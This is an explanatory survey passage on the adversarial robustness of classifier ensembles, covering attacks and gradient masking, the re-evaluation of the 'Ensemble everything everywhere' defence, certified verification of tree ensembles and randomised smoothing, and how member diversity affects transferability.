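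In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) compared such methods on detectors of network intrusions, malware and spam. Their platform includes 15 attacks and 12 detectors, and it alters only features that an attacker could really change. On one intrusion dataset, the apparent benefit of combining trees depended on the attack. An attack called ZOO fooled a single decision tree on 99.74% of inputs but a random forest, which is a bagged ensemble of trees, on only 13.69%. Under the same limit on changes to the input, the NES attack fooled the tree on 33.85% of inputs and the forest on 37.72%. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels, fooled the forest on 97.93%, though under a different kind of limit. Zhang, Liu and Dong also tuned a weighted blend of two attacks to each target, and it fooled ensembles of trees, of neural networks and of both on more than half of the inputs.

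Random preprocessing, such as added noise, also makes attacks harder because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. AutoAttack's version for random defences averages over 20 draws and leaves out FAB, whose altered pictures lie so close to the boundary between labels that a little noise can push them back across it. For ensembles that draw a member at random, averaging gradients can mislead the search, as results from the ARC attack showed.

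Finally, the attacker can target single members or the whole ensemble. Either is legitimate, because any picture counts if it lies in U(x) and fools the real ensemble. An attack on one member may work when an attack on the whole gets stuck, as happened with Strauss and colleagues' ten networks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on several combinations of weak defences, each adapted to the whole combination. The combinations were not much stronger than their parts.

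All these features can cause gradient masking, in which the gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. It was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on it. They list several warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them, as with network A;
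- random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses;
- a larger bound does not make the attack more successful;
- some examples survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) presented an ensemble that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training.

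The input is a stack of four copies of the picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy has random noise, small shifts, and slight changes of contrast and colour. The ensemble's members are simple classifiers attached to different layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack caused a dog to be classified as a car at the last layer, classifiers attached to the middle layers mostly still classified it as a dog.

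The third idea, CrossMax, is a rule for combining the members' logits that limits the influence of a confident mistake. It subtracts each member's highest logit from all that member's logits, and then subtracts each label's highest value across members. For each label it outputs the median of the results, or the third-highest value when the members are layers of one network. Here is a small invented case with three members:

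| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Member 3 (fooled) | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| Mean of logits | 3.33 | 4.67 | | |
| CrossMax (median) | | | 0 | −1 |

The mean gives dog because one member is very confident, while CrossMax gives cat. But CrossMax's output depends only on member 2. Small changes in the logits of members 1 and 3 don't affect it, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool them.

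Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the design with AutoAttack's version for random defences. An ensemble of three of these self-ensembles reached about 72% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 (128 test images) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (512 test images), compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. Attacks on the model also produced images with recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very likely that CrossMax was not masking gradients.

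Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the model with the published code. Using AutoAttack, they measured adversarial accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results published alongside that code. To check for masking, they plotted the loss around a test picture. The plot was full of sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices. They also retrained the last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack, which found one only 60% of the time.

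Their own attack used only known techniques. The main one was to replace CrossMax with a plain mean, attack that easier model, and present the resulting pictures to the real one. Accuracy fell as follows, in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on the model with a plain mean | 32.6 | 22.2 |
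| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more random draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with an adapted APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax when computing the attack lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points. The attacks were always tested on the real model with CrossMax in place, so the drop shows that much of the defence's apparent robustness came from masking. Its accuracy of 10.9% is well below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieves under AutoAttack.

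These figures come from 100 test images. The CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over ten runs, and the small sample adds a standard error of about 3 points. The true value for this attack on the full test set might therefore be 6% or 17%, but can't plausibly be near 62%. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did not attack the larger versions of the defence because those were not public. They include one with adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% on CIFAR-10.

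Fort discovered a serious error in the first version of the re-evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the bound of 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. After k stages a picture could differ from the original by k times the allowed amount, and the final changes were up to ten times too large. Such pictures lie outside U(x), so the accuracy measured on them was not an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy and could have been far below it.

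The corrected version includes results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. To prevent the same mistake, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the pictures from their PGD attack to disk and used a second program to check them against the original pictures and the original defence. An attack may still leave U(x) during its search, as long as the final picture is within the limit. The adapted APGD attack starts with three times the allowed bound, because promising directions are easier to find there, and then shrinks the bound.

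### Accuracy over a range of bounds

All these results use a single conventional bound, 8/255. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change to each picture that causes an error, so one search per picture gives the accuracy at every bound. Suppose the smallest changes for five pictures are 0, 3, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the classifier mislabels the unaltered picture. Accuracy is then 80% at a bound of 2/255, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

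In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built sets of such attacks and kept, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any attack in the set found. They used 17 robust models to choose the attacks and divide the computation among them, then tested the sets on 13 others. For l-infinity changes, their largest set estimated the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. At AutoAttack's usual bound, it did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average. For l2 changes at the usual bound, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, and its accuracy estimates were 1.5 points lower on average.

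Two defences' curves of adversarial accuracy against the bound can cross. Scionis and colleagues show two pairs of models whose order reverses beyond the usual bound. For two CIFAR-10 models under l2 changes, the one trained only against l-infinity changes has 71.1% adversarial accuracy at a bound of 0.5, and the one trained against three kinds of change has 58.9%. At larger bounds the second model has the higher accuracy, and the areas under the two curves are almost equal. Two ImageNet models under l-infinity changes have 53.9% and 45.2% adversarial accuracy at a bound of 4/255, and their order also reverses at larger bounds.

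This was the only such reversal they observed for l-infinity changes, but rankings shifted considerably over the full range of bounds. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l-infinity changes, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five under l2 changes. An ensemble that beats its members at 8/255 therefore might not beat them at 4/255 or 12/255.

A curve of adversarial accuracy against the perturbation bound can also expose a faulty evaluation. It must equal ordinary accuracy at a bound of 0 and can never rise as the bound grows. At an l-infinity bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its adversarial accuracy can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined an ensemble based on error-correcting codes whose published accuracy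 at this bound was nearly 40%. They recognised the figure as a sign of gradient masking before attacking the model.

Minimum-norm attacks still need to be adapted to the defence. Scionis and colleagues' collection contains only gradient-based attacks, and they note that it can't reliably test defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. The attacks would therefore need adapting before they could reliably test majority votes, tree ensembles or CrossMax.

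### What an evaluation of an ensemble should report

A reader needs enough information to judge how close the measured accuracy is likely to be to the true one. At a minimum, an evaluation should give:

- the perturbation set, the exact rule that combines the members, and the accuracy on unaltered inputs;
- the share of examples that survive every attack, along with the result of each attack separately, since large differences between them can reveal masking;
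- the loss that each adaptive attack maximised, any part of the ensemble that the attack replaced or smoothed, and the results of attacks on single members as well as on the whole;
- the number of steps, restarts and random draws, with evidence that further increases no longer lower the accuracy;
- the number of test examples, since at an accuracy of 50% the standard error is 5 points for 100 examples, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000;
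- accuracy over a range of bounds, up to one at which it should fall to chance;
- the altered inputs themselves, so that others can check that they lie in U(x) and fool the real ensemble.

To show that combining classifiers helped, the evaluation also has to compare the ensemble with its members and with a single network that uses as much computation. These comparisons are uncertain because accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. If a member scores 46% and the ensemble 50%, the ensemble may be more robust, or the attack may work less well against it, because combining members often makes gradients less useful. A stronger attack can reduce this uncertainty, but only a certificate, which gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, can remove it.

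## Proving an ensemble's adversarial accuracy

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof, called a certificate, that no allowed change to an input alters the ensemble's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the ensemble labels correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate. It is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy on the same test set.

An exact verifier finds either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input, so it gives the exact adversarial accuracy. Verifiers that use less compute sometimes return "unknown". Suppose a verifier certifies 60 of 100 pictures and an attack finds adversarial examples for 25 of the others. Adversarial accuracy then lies between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of the 15 undecided pictures have adversarial examples.

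Exact verification is often feasible for ensembles of decision trees but infeasible for the best neural networks. Tree ensembles are popular for tabular data such as bank transactions or medical measurements.

### Checking a single tree

A decision tree compares one feature of the input (one of its numbers) with a threshold, goes left or right depending on the result, and repeats until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label or a score. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each comparison only narrows the interval allowed for one feature.

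Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use these boxes to compute the smallest l-infinity change that fools a tree. For each leaf with a wrong label, the verifier works out how far each feature has to move to enter the leaf's box. The largest of these movements is the l-infinity distance to the leaf, so the smallest change that causes an error is

r* = min over leaves with a wrong label of [ max over features of the distance from the feature's value to the leaf's interval ].

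If r* is above the attacker's limit, the tree is robust on that example. The verifier can update the distance as it moves down the tree, so it visits each node only once and its running time grows linearly with the size of the tree.

### Why a forest is harder

To fool a vote, the attacker needs one input that reaches wrong leaves in most of the trees, and those leaves' boxes may not overlap. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with three trees whose thresholds on the same feature are 10, 12 and 17. In a simplified version, tree A is right if the feature is above 10, tree B if it is at most 12, and tree C if it is at most 17. The feature's true value is 11 and the attacker can change it by up to 2:

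| Value presented | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | wrong | right | right | right |
| above 10, up to 12 | right | right | right | right |
| above 12, up to 13 | right | wrong | right | right |

The attacker can fool A or B, but no single value fools both, so the vote is robust. A change of 1 is enough to fool A, and a slightly larger change fools B. The vote stays correct until the change exceeds 6, when the feature passes 17 and both B and C are wrong.

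A verifier can easily list every combination of leaves for three small trees, but K trees with n leaves each have up to n^K combinations. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that the general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Chen and colleagues turn the search into a graph problem. They draw a point for each leaf whose box overlaps U(x), and join two points if the leaves' boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a region, because the same is true of intervals along each feature. A clique with one leaf from every tree therefore corresponds to an input that the attacker can present. The ensemble fails if the leaves of some such clique add up to a wrong prediction. The example has five points and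 three cliques of this kind, one for each row of the table, and no line joins the wrong leaves of A and B.

The search takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features, so it is manageable with few trees or few features. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, also list combinations exhaustively and drop those that no input can reach. They found this practical for data with few features and up to 25 trees, with depths of up to 20.

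For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a bound instead. In the example, each right leaf scores +1 and each wrong leaf −1. The crudest bound adds each tree's worst reachable score, −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it can't certify the vote. If the verifier first merges A and B and lists only their compatible leaves, the possible sums are 0, 2 and 0. Adding C's score to the worst of these gives +1, which proves the vote is right. The full algorithm merges trees in small groups and then merges the groups. It can stop after any round with a valid bound, and the last round gives the exact answer.

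They tested it on boosted ensembles and compared it with an attack and with an exact method, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and HIGGS contains particle-physics data. All features run from 0 to 1, and distances and times are averages per example:

| Dataset | Trees | Smallest change found by attack | Exact smallest change | Proven lower bound | Time, exact | Time, bound |
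|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |

On HIGGS, the bound was about 3,000 times faster to compute than the exact value and reached 79% of it. The ratios for MNIST and HIGGS are approximate because the exact method was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on 50 examples instead of 500. A standard shortcut, which lets MILP's yes-or-no variables take fractional values, took 50 minutes per example on HIGGS and gave a bound of only 0.00035.

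The attack did badly on the larger ensembles. On web spam, the smallest change it found was about 35 times the true minimum, so an evaluation using only this attack would have greatly overstated the ensemble's robustness.

### Forests designed to be easy to check

The hard cases arise when different trees use the same feature with nearby thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues rule these out in advance by using what they call a large-spread ensemble, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the attacker's limit. If the limit is 2, the thresholds must differ by more than 4, so 12 and 17 are allowed but 10 and 12 aren't.

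An allowed change can then push a feature across thresholds in only one tree. The smallest attacks on different trees therefore alter different features, and the attacker can combine them. Under an l-infinity limit, the combined change is only as large as the largest individual change, so it stays within the limit. The verifier can therefore check each tree separately and count the trees that the attacker can fool. With two labels and an odd number of trees, the vote fails exactly when the attacker can fool more than half of the trees.

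Under an l-infinity limit, a large-spread forest loses the protection an ordinary forest gets from trees that fail at incompatible inputs, so most of its trees must each resist attacks on their own.

Ordinary training seldom produces such a forest. In preliminary experiments, any two trees from a standard random forest violated the condition. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train several times as many trees as they need. They pick one at random, then repeatedly try to add the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. They move conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discard the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds.

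The next table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest l-infinity limit they tried for each task. Figures are percentages, and ranges mean that the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some examples:

| Task | Limit | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or dresses | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
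| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The restriction lowered ordinary accuracy by 0 to 10 points. For web spam, it lowered accuracy by nine points and raised adversarial accuracy by one, which makes it a poor choice if robustness is the only aim. Smaller forests of 25 trees lost at most two points, though they were often less accurate to begin with.

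Large-spread forests were far easier to verify than ordinary forests. On the digit images, the exact verifier for ordinary forests left 166 of about 4,200 test images undecided after ten minutes each. The verifier for large-spread forests decided all the images in a total of 129 seconds.

Boosted ensembles add up their trees' scores, so counting the trees that an attacker can fool isn't enough. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024), the verifier finds the reachable leaf in each tree that most favours the wrong label, and adds up these leaves' scores. This takes linear time for large-spread ensembles under an l-infinity limit on the perturbation. Under other limits, such as l2, the attacker must divide a limited total perturbation among the trees, which differ in how much perturbation an attack needs and how much it changes the score. This resembles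 the knapsack problem, and verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

Boosting also reduced the loss of accuracy. On three datasets, the large-spread ensembles were as accurate as ordinary boosted ones under l-infinity limits and lost at most three percentage points under the other limits. For web spam at a limit of 0.0008, the verifier could only narrow the ordinary ensemble's adversarial accuracy to between 61% and 97%, but it found the large-spread ensemble's exact value, 96%. The ordinary ensemble may be just as robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

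### Training trees to be robust

An ordinary tree places its thresholds where they best separate the training labels. A robust splitting rule instead scores each threshold as if an attacker had moved the nearby examples to whichever side does the most damage. Other methods change the loss that boosting minimises or add random noise to the training data.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared six such methods with ordinary random forests and boosted trees on six datasets, and checked the results with an exact verifier. For each dataset they chose an l-infinity limit at which an attacker could overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. They then tuned every method for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy. Groot, a forest with a robust splitting rule, and Robust Boost, a boosted ensemble of one-threshold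 trees, were among the most robust. The figures are median accuracy and adversarial accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 78 / 78 |
| Malware | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 60 |
| Radar signals | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 92 / 90 |
| Wine | 97 / 86 | 97 / 86 | 94 / 83 |
| German credit | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 73 / 72 |
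| Adult income | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 |

Robust training helped greatly with fraud and malware, somewhat with radar signals, and hardly at all with the rest. The fraud result needs some caution because attacks within the chosen limit were supposed to overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but they overturned almost 90% for the forest in the table, which had different settings. A classifier that always chose the more common label would also get Robust Boost's two equal figures. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that ordinary boosted trees tended towards choosing that label on the fraud data.

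Training a Groot forest took between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds, while training with Robust Boost took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes. But verifying a Groot forest took 10 to 100 times longer than training it, and boosted trees were generally quicker to verify than forests. Verification time matters because anyone who tunes a model for proven robustness has to verify every candidate.

### Randomised smoothing

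For neural networks, the certificates that scale best apply to a modified classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture, many times over, and outputs the label that the network chooses most often. If the network gives the top label with probability at least p under this noise and any other label with probability at most 1 − p, no change with an l2 length below

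R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25, the certified radius R is 0.32 if p is 0.9, and 0.58 if p is 0.99.

The verifier estimates p from a finite sample and uses a lower confidence limit, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1 requires p to be at least 0.99997. At 95% confidence, that takes about 95,000 noisy copies, all with the same label.

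A simplified model shows why an ensemble can enlarge the radius. Suppose there are two labels, and that one network's lead for the true label on a noisy picture is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. The network is right with probability Φ(μ/s), so its certified radius is σμ/s. Now average the scores of M such networks, all given the same noisy picture, and let ρ be the correlation between their leads. The mean lead is still μ, but its variance falls from s² to

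s² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M ).

With five networks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 77% of s, so the radius grows by 29%. At that correlation, the radius can grow by at most 41%, however many networks are averaged. If the leads are perfectly correlated, averaging does not enlarge the radius.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, measured the effect on real networks. They compared a single smoothed network with SWEEN, an earlier method that smooths a weighted average of networks, and with their own ensemble of five. CEAR trains each network at a different noise level, between half and one and a half times a base value. Its training labels are probabilities from another network, which also convey how similar the classes are. One version of CEAR weights each network by its certified accuracy on separate validation data. Its certified accuracy, in per cent, compares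 with the others as follows (TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes):

| Dataset | Noise σ | l2 radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.0 | 77 | 84 | 75 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 50 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0 | 76 | 77 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 37 | 46 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
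| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.125 | 0.4 | 8 | 13 | 20 |

The ensembles help mainly at larger radii, as the model predicts, because lower variance enlarges the certified radius but seldom changes the predicted label. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, SWEEN gains one point over a single network at radius 0 and nine points at radius 0.5. CEAR isn't always better than SWEEN. Another version, which takes a geometric median of the networks' probabilities and trains them all at the same noise level, often does best at small radii. One TinyImageNet result for a single network must be a mistake, because the certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows.

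Both ensembles took about five times as long as the single network to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Sadig and colleagues did not test a larger single network with the same running time, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

CEAR also adds noise at prediction time to obscure the gradients, which would be a weakness in an attack-based evaluation. The certified figures don't have this weakness because they don't depend on any attack.

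These guarantees are still weak by the usual standard for CIFAR-10. If all 3,072 colour values change by 8/255, the l2 length of the change is 1.74. A certificate for radius 1.75 therefore covers the whole l-infinity perturbation set at 8/255, but CEAR provides one for only 10% of pictures. The best network on RobustBench has 75.28% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, measured with attacks. Much of the difference may come from the method of proof, since a network can resist l-infinity changes without resisting every l2 change of the same length.

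### Certifying members together

A verifier that checks each network separately can miss an ensemble's robustness, because the networks may each fail on different versions of the same picture.

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) certify the average of the networks' scores directly. Averaging is a linear operation, so the networks and their average form one larger network that a verifier for single networks can check. The verifier they used encloses all the outputs an attacker could produce in a larger, simpler region. If every point in that region gives the right label, the ensemble is robust.

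The same certificate covers an ensemble that answers only when all members agree. If the average favours the true label at z, then for any wrong label, at least one member must favour the true label over it, so the members can't all agree on a wrong one. The member that prevents the error may vary with z, and no member needs its own certificate. The guarantee is weaker than adversarial accuracy, however, because an attacker may still make the members disagree, so that the ensemble gives no answer.

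On MNIST with an l-infinity limit of 0.1, the verifier certified 72.7% of test images for a single robustly trained network. For ensembles averaging two, five and ten networks, the best figures were 78.1%, 85.3% and 85.6%. Jonas and Evans trained each member to protect only some of the digits. The network that protected only the digit 3 was certified on 8.5% of all test images but 84.2% of the 3s.

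Most of this improvement came from specialisation. With ten members and a unanimity rule, the certified share was already 85.4%, close to the 85.6% for the average. Majority voting did much worse. With five members, separate certificates covered almost no images, because more than half the members would need a certificate on the same image. The ten networks also used ten times the computation of the single one, and Jonas and Evans note that their methods can so far handle only very small networks.

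### From the test set to new examples

A certificate for one picture of a ship doesn't prove anything about other pictures. A useful classifier can't be proved robust on every possible input either, because it has to change its label somewhere, and inputs close to that boundary can't be robust. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university with a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost the same grade must receive different decisions.

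Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore only an estimate of the certified share under the distribution D, even if every proof is exact. Jonas and Evans report 1,000 test images, of which 853 had certificates for the unanimous ensemble of ten networks. With n images and an observed share p, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ),

which here runs from 83.1% to 87.5%. An exact verifier would leave the same kind of uncertainty about adversarial accuracy. With an attack, sampling error comes on top of the adversarial examples that the attack missed.

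The interval assumes that the test images are independent draws from D and that nobody used them to choose the ensemble. If researchers test twenty ensembles on the same images and report the best, its score will tend to be too high. Training examples also violate this assumption, because training selects the classifier for doing well on them. Even if an exact verifier proves that a classifier has no robust error on its training sample, its robust error on new examples may be much higher.

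## Diversity among members and shared weaknesses

Researchers have mostly tried to make ensembles more robust by making their members differ, in the hope that an input that fools one member will not fool the rest.

### The argument for diversity

The argument has three premises:

1. Under attack, each member errs on fewer than half of the pictures.
2. The members err separately, so an error by one does not make an error by another more likely.
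3. All members receive the same input, so the attacker has to fool at least half of them with it.

Suppose each member errs on 30% of attacked pictures, independently of the others. A vote of three is wrong when two or three members are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

For five members the figure is 16.3%, and it falls towards zero as the ensemble grows.

The third premise follows from how a vote works, but the first often fails. If each member errs on 60% of attacked pictures, the same calculation gives an error rate of 64.8% for three members and 68.3% for five, so voting makes the result worse. The CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench err on an average of 46.6% of pictures under perturbations of up to 8/255. At that rate, a vote of three independent members would still err on about 45%.

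The second premise is harder to judge because the 30% can mean two things. It might be each member's robust error, with the vulnerable pictures spread independently among the members. Then the robust error of a vote of three is at most 21.6%, whatever the attacker does, because the vote can be fooled only on pictures where at least two members are vulnerable. But pictures that are hard for one network tend to be hard for others. Dbouk and Shanbhag's independently trained networks were mostly vulnerable on the same pictures, and to the same perturbations.

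Alternatively, 30% might be each member's failure rate at one particular perturbation of each picture. An attacker who can choose among several perturbations then succeeds much more often. Suppose there are ten, and three members err independently with probability 0.3 at each. The majority vote is right at any one perturbation with probability 0.784, but at all ten with probability 0.784¹⁰, or 8.8%. The ensemble's robust error is therefore 91%, against 97% for a single member, even though all the errors are independent.

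This second reading matters for two theorems by Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set contains all the models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one, and the theorems concern a majority vote over k of them. They fix a rule for perturbing each input and assume that every member errs on the perturbed inputs with probability at most p, where p is below 1/2. If the errors are independent, then

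probability that the vote is wrong ≤ ( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^k.

With p = 0.3, the bound is 65% for five members, far above the exact 16.3%, but only 0.015% for 101. If the correlation between two members' errors can be as high as ρ, the bound no longer falls to zero. As the ensemble grows, it approaches

p(1 − p)ρ / ( p(1 − p)ρ + (1/2 − p)² ).

For p = 0.3, this limit is 5% when ρ is 0.01, 21% when ρ is 0.05 and 34% when ρ is 0.1. So with a correlation of only 0.1, the ensemble is not guaranteed to beat a single member no matter how many members vote, although it may.

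The theorems assume, but do not prove, that the correlation between members' errors is low. An attacker who knows all the members will look for perturbations that fool several at once, and the members' errors are correlated under such perturbations.

### Transferability

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model other than the one it was made for. Attackers who cannot inspect a model rely on this. They train a substitute on similar data, make adversarial images that fool it, and give those images to the real model.

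How well an attack transfers between two models depends on how similar they are. Hsu and colleagues note that, on any set of attacked inputs, two models' error rates can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which they disagree. If an attack raises one model's error to 80%, and a second model disagrees with the first on 10% of the attacked inputs, the second errs on at least 70%.

For linear classifiers with two labels, the angle between two classifiers' weight vectors determines exactly how much of an attack on one carries over to the other. Suppose each weight vector has length 1, and define a classifier's margin as the amount by which its score favours the true label. The l2 attack of length η that most reduces one classifier's margin lowers it by η, and lowers the other's by η cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weight vectors. Half of the attack's effect carries over at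 60 degrees, and none does at 90 degrees.

An attacker who targets several members together can still fool a majority vote, even when attacks transfer poorly between members. Take three classifiers with weight vectors at right angles, each with a margin of 1. An attack slightly longer than 1 can fool any one of them without affecting the others. Moving a distance η diagonally between two of the weight vectors reduces both margins by η/√2, so an attack slightly longer than 1.41 fools two members and therefore the vote. Even a complete lack of transfer among three members thus increases the required perturbation by only 41%. For an odd number M of such members, the required length is about √((M + 1)/2), which is 1.73 for five members and 7.1 for 101, so diversity can in principle help a good deal.

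Real networks are much further from this ideal. Hsu and colleagues attacked ten image classifiers that shared a pretrained network but differed in their later parts, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on photographs of animals. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0% for the classifier under attack and to an average of 61.7% for the other nine. The average drop for the other nine was two thirds as large as the drop for the attacked classifier, although Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer.

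Researchers searched exhaustively for inputs that fool up to ten small decision trees at once. On six tabular datasets, with 100 examples each, the trees' accuracy on the attacked inputs rose as the attack had to fool more trees. This supports the case for diversity, but a vote among the trees is easier to fool than all of them together, because it fails when only half the trees do.

In network intrusion detection, voting did little to stop transferred attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* reports that these attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities, and 52% against a model trained to combine the members' outputs. The ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) of 0.87 on the robustness tests, lower than some individual models.

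Transfer rates describe pairs of models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure a whole pool of models by counting how many altered versions of an input an attacker needs for a given share of the pool to err on at least one version. If a single version is enough for half the pool, it also defeats a majority vote. They find these versions with attack programs and a greedy search, so their counts are upper bounds on the number needed.

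One study compared three pools of classifiers for handwritten digits. In the first, the networks differed only in their random starting parameters. In the second, they also differed in training data and training method, and in the third, in architecture as well. At an l-infinity bound of 0.05, an attacker needed substantially more attacks against the third pool than against either of the others. The third pool also required more attacks at larger bounds.

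They then took 20 networks from the most varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single "teacher" network. Fooling 85% of the pool then took considerably fewer attacks, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. They found the same tendency in pools of language models fine-tuned on a shared model's outputs. Members can therefore come to share weaknesses without becoming easier to fool individually, and testing them one at a time will not reveal the change.

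### Methods that train members to differ

Several methods add a term to the training loss to discourage shared weaknesses. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, start from the gradients that attacks follow. If two members' gradients point the same way, a step that raises one loss will probably raise the other. Their method, GAL (gradient alignment loss), therefore adds

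λ log Σ_{a<b} exp( cos(g_a, g_b) )

to the members' average loss, where g_a is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the picture and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum runs over all pairs, and the pairs with the most closely aligned gradients contribute most.

Geometry limits how far the members' gradients can diverge. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but among five, at least one pair must have a cosine of −1/4 or higher. The gradients also describe the loss only near the original picture, and they may line up elsewhere in U(x).

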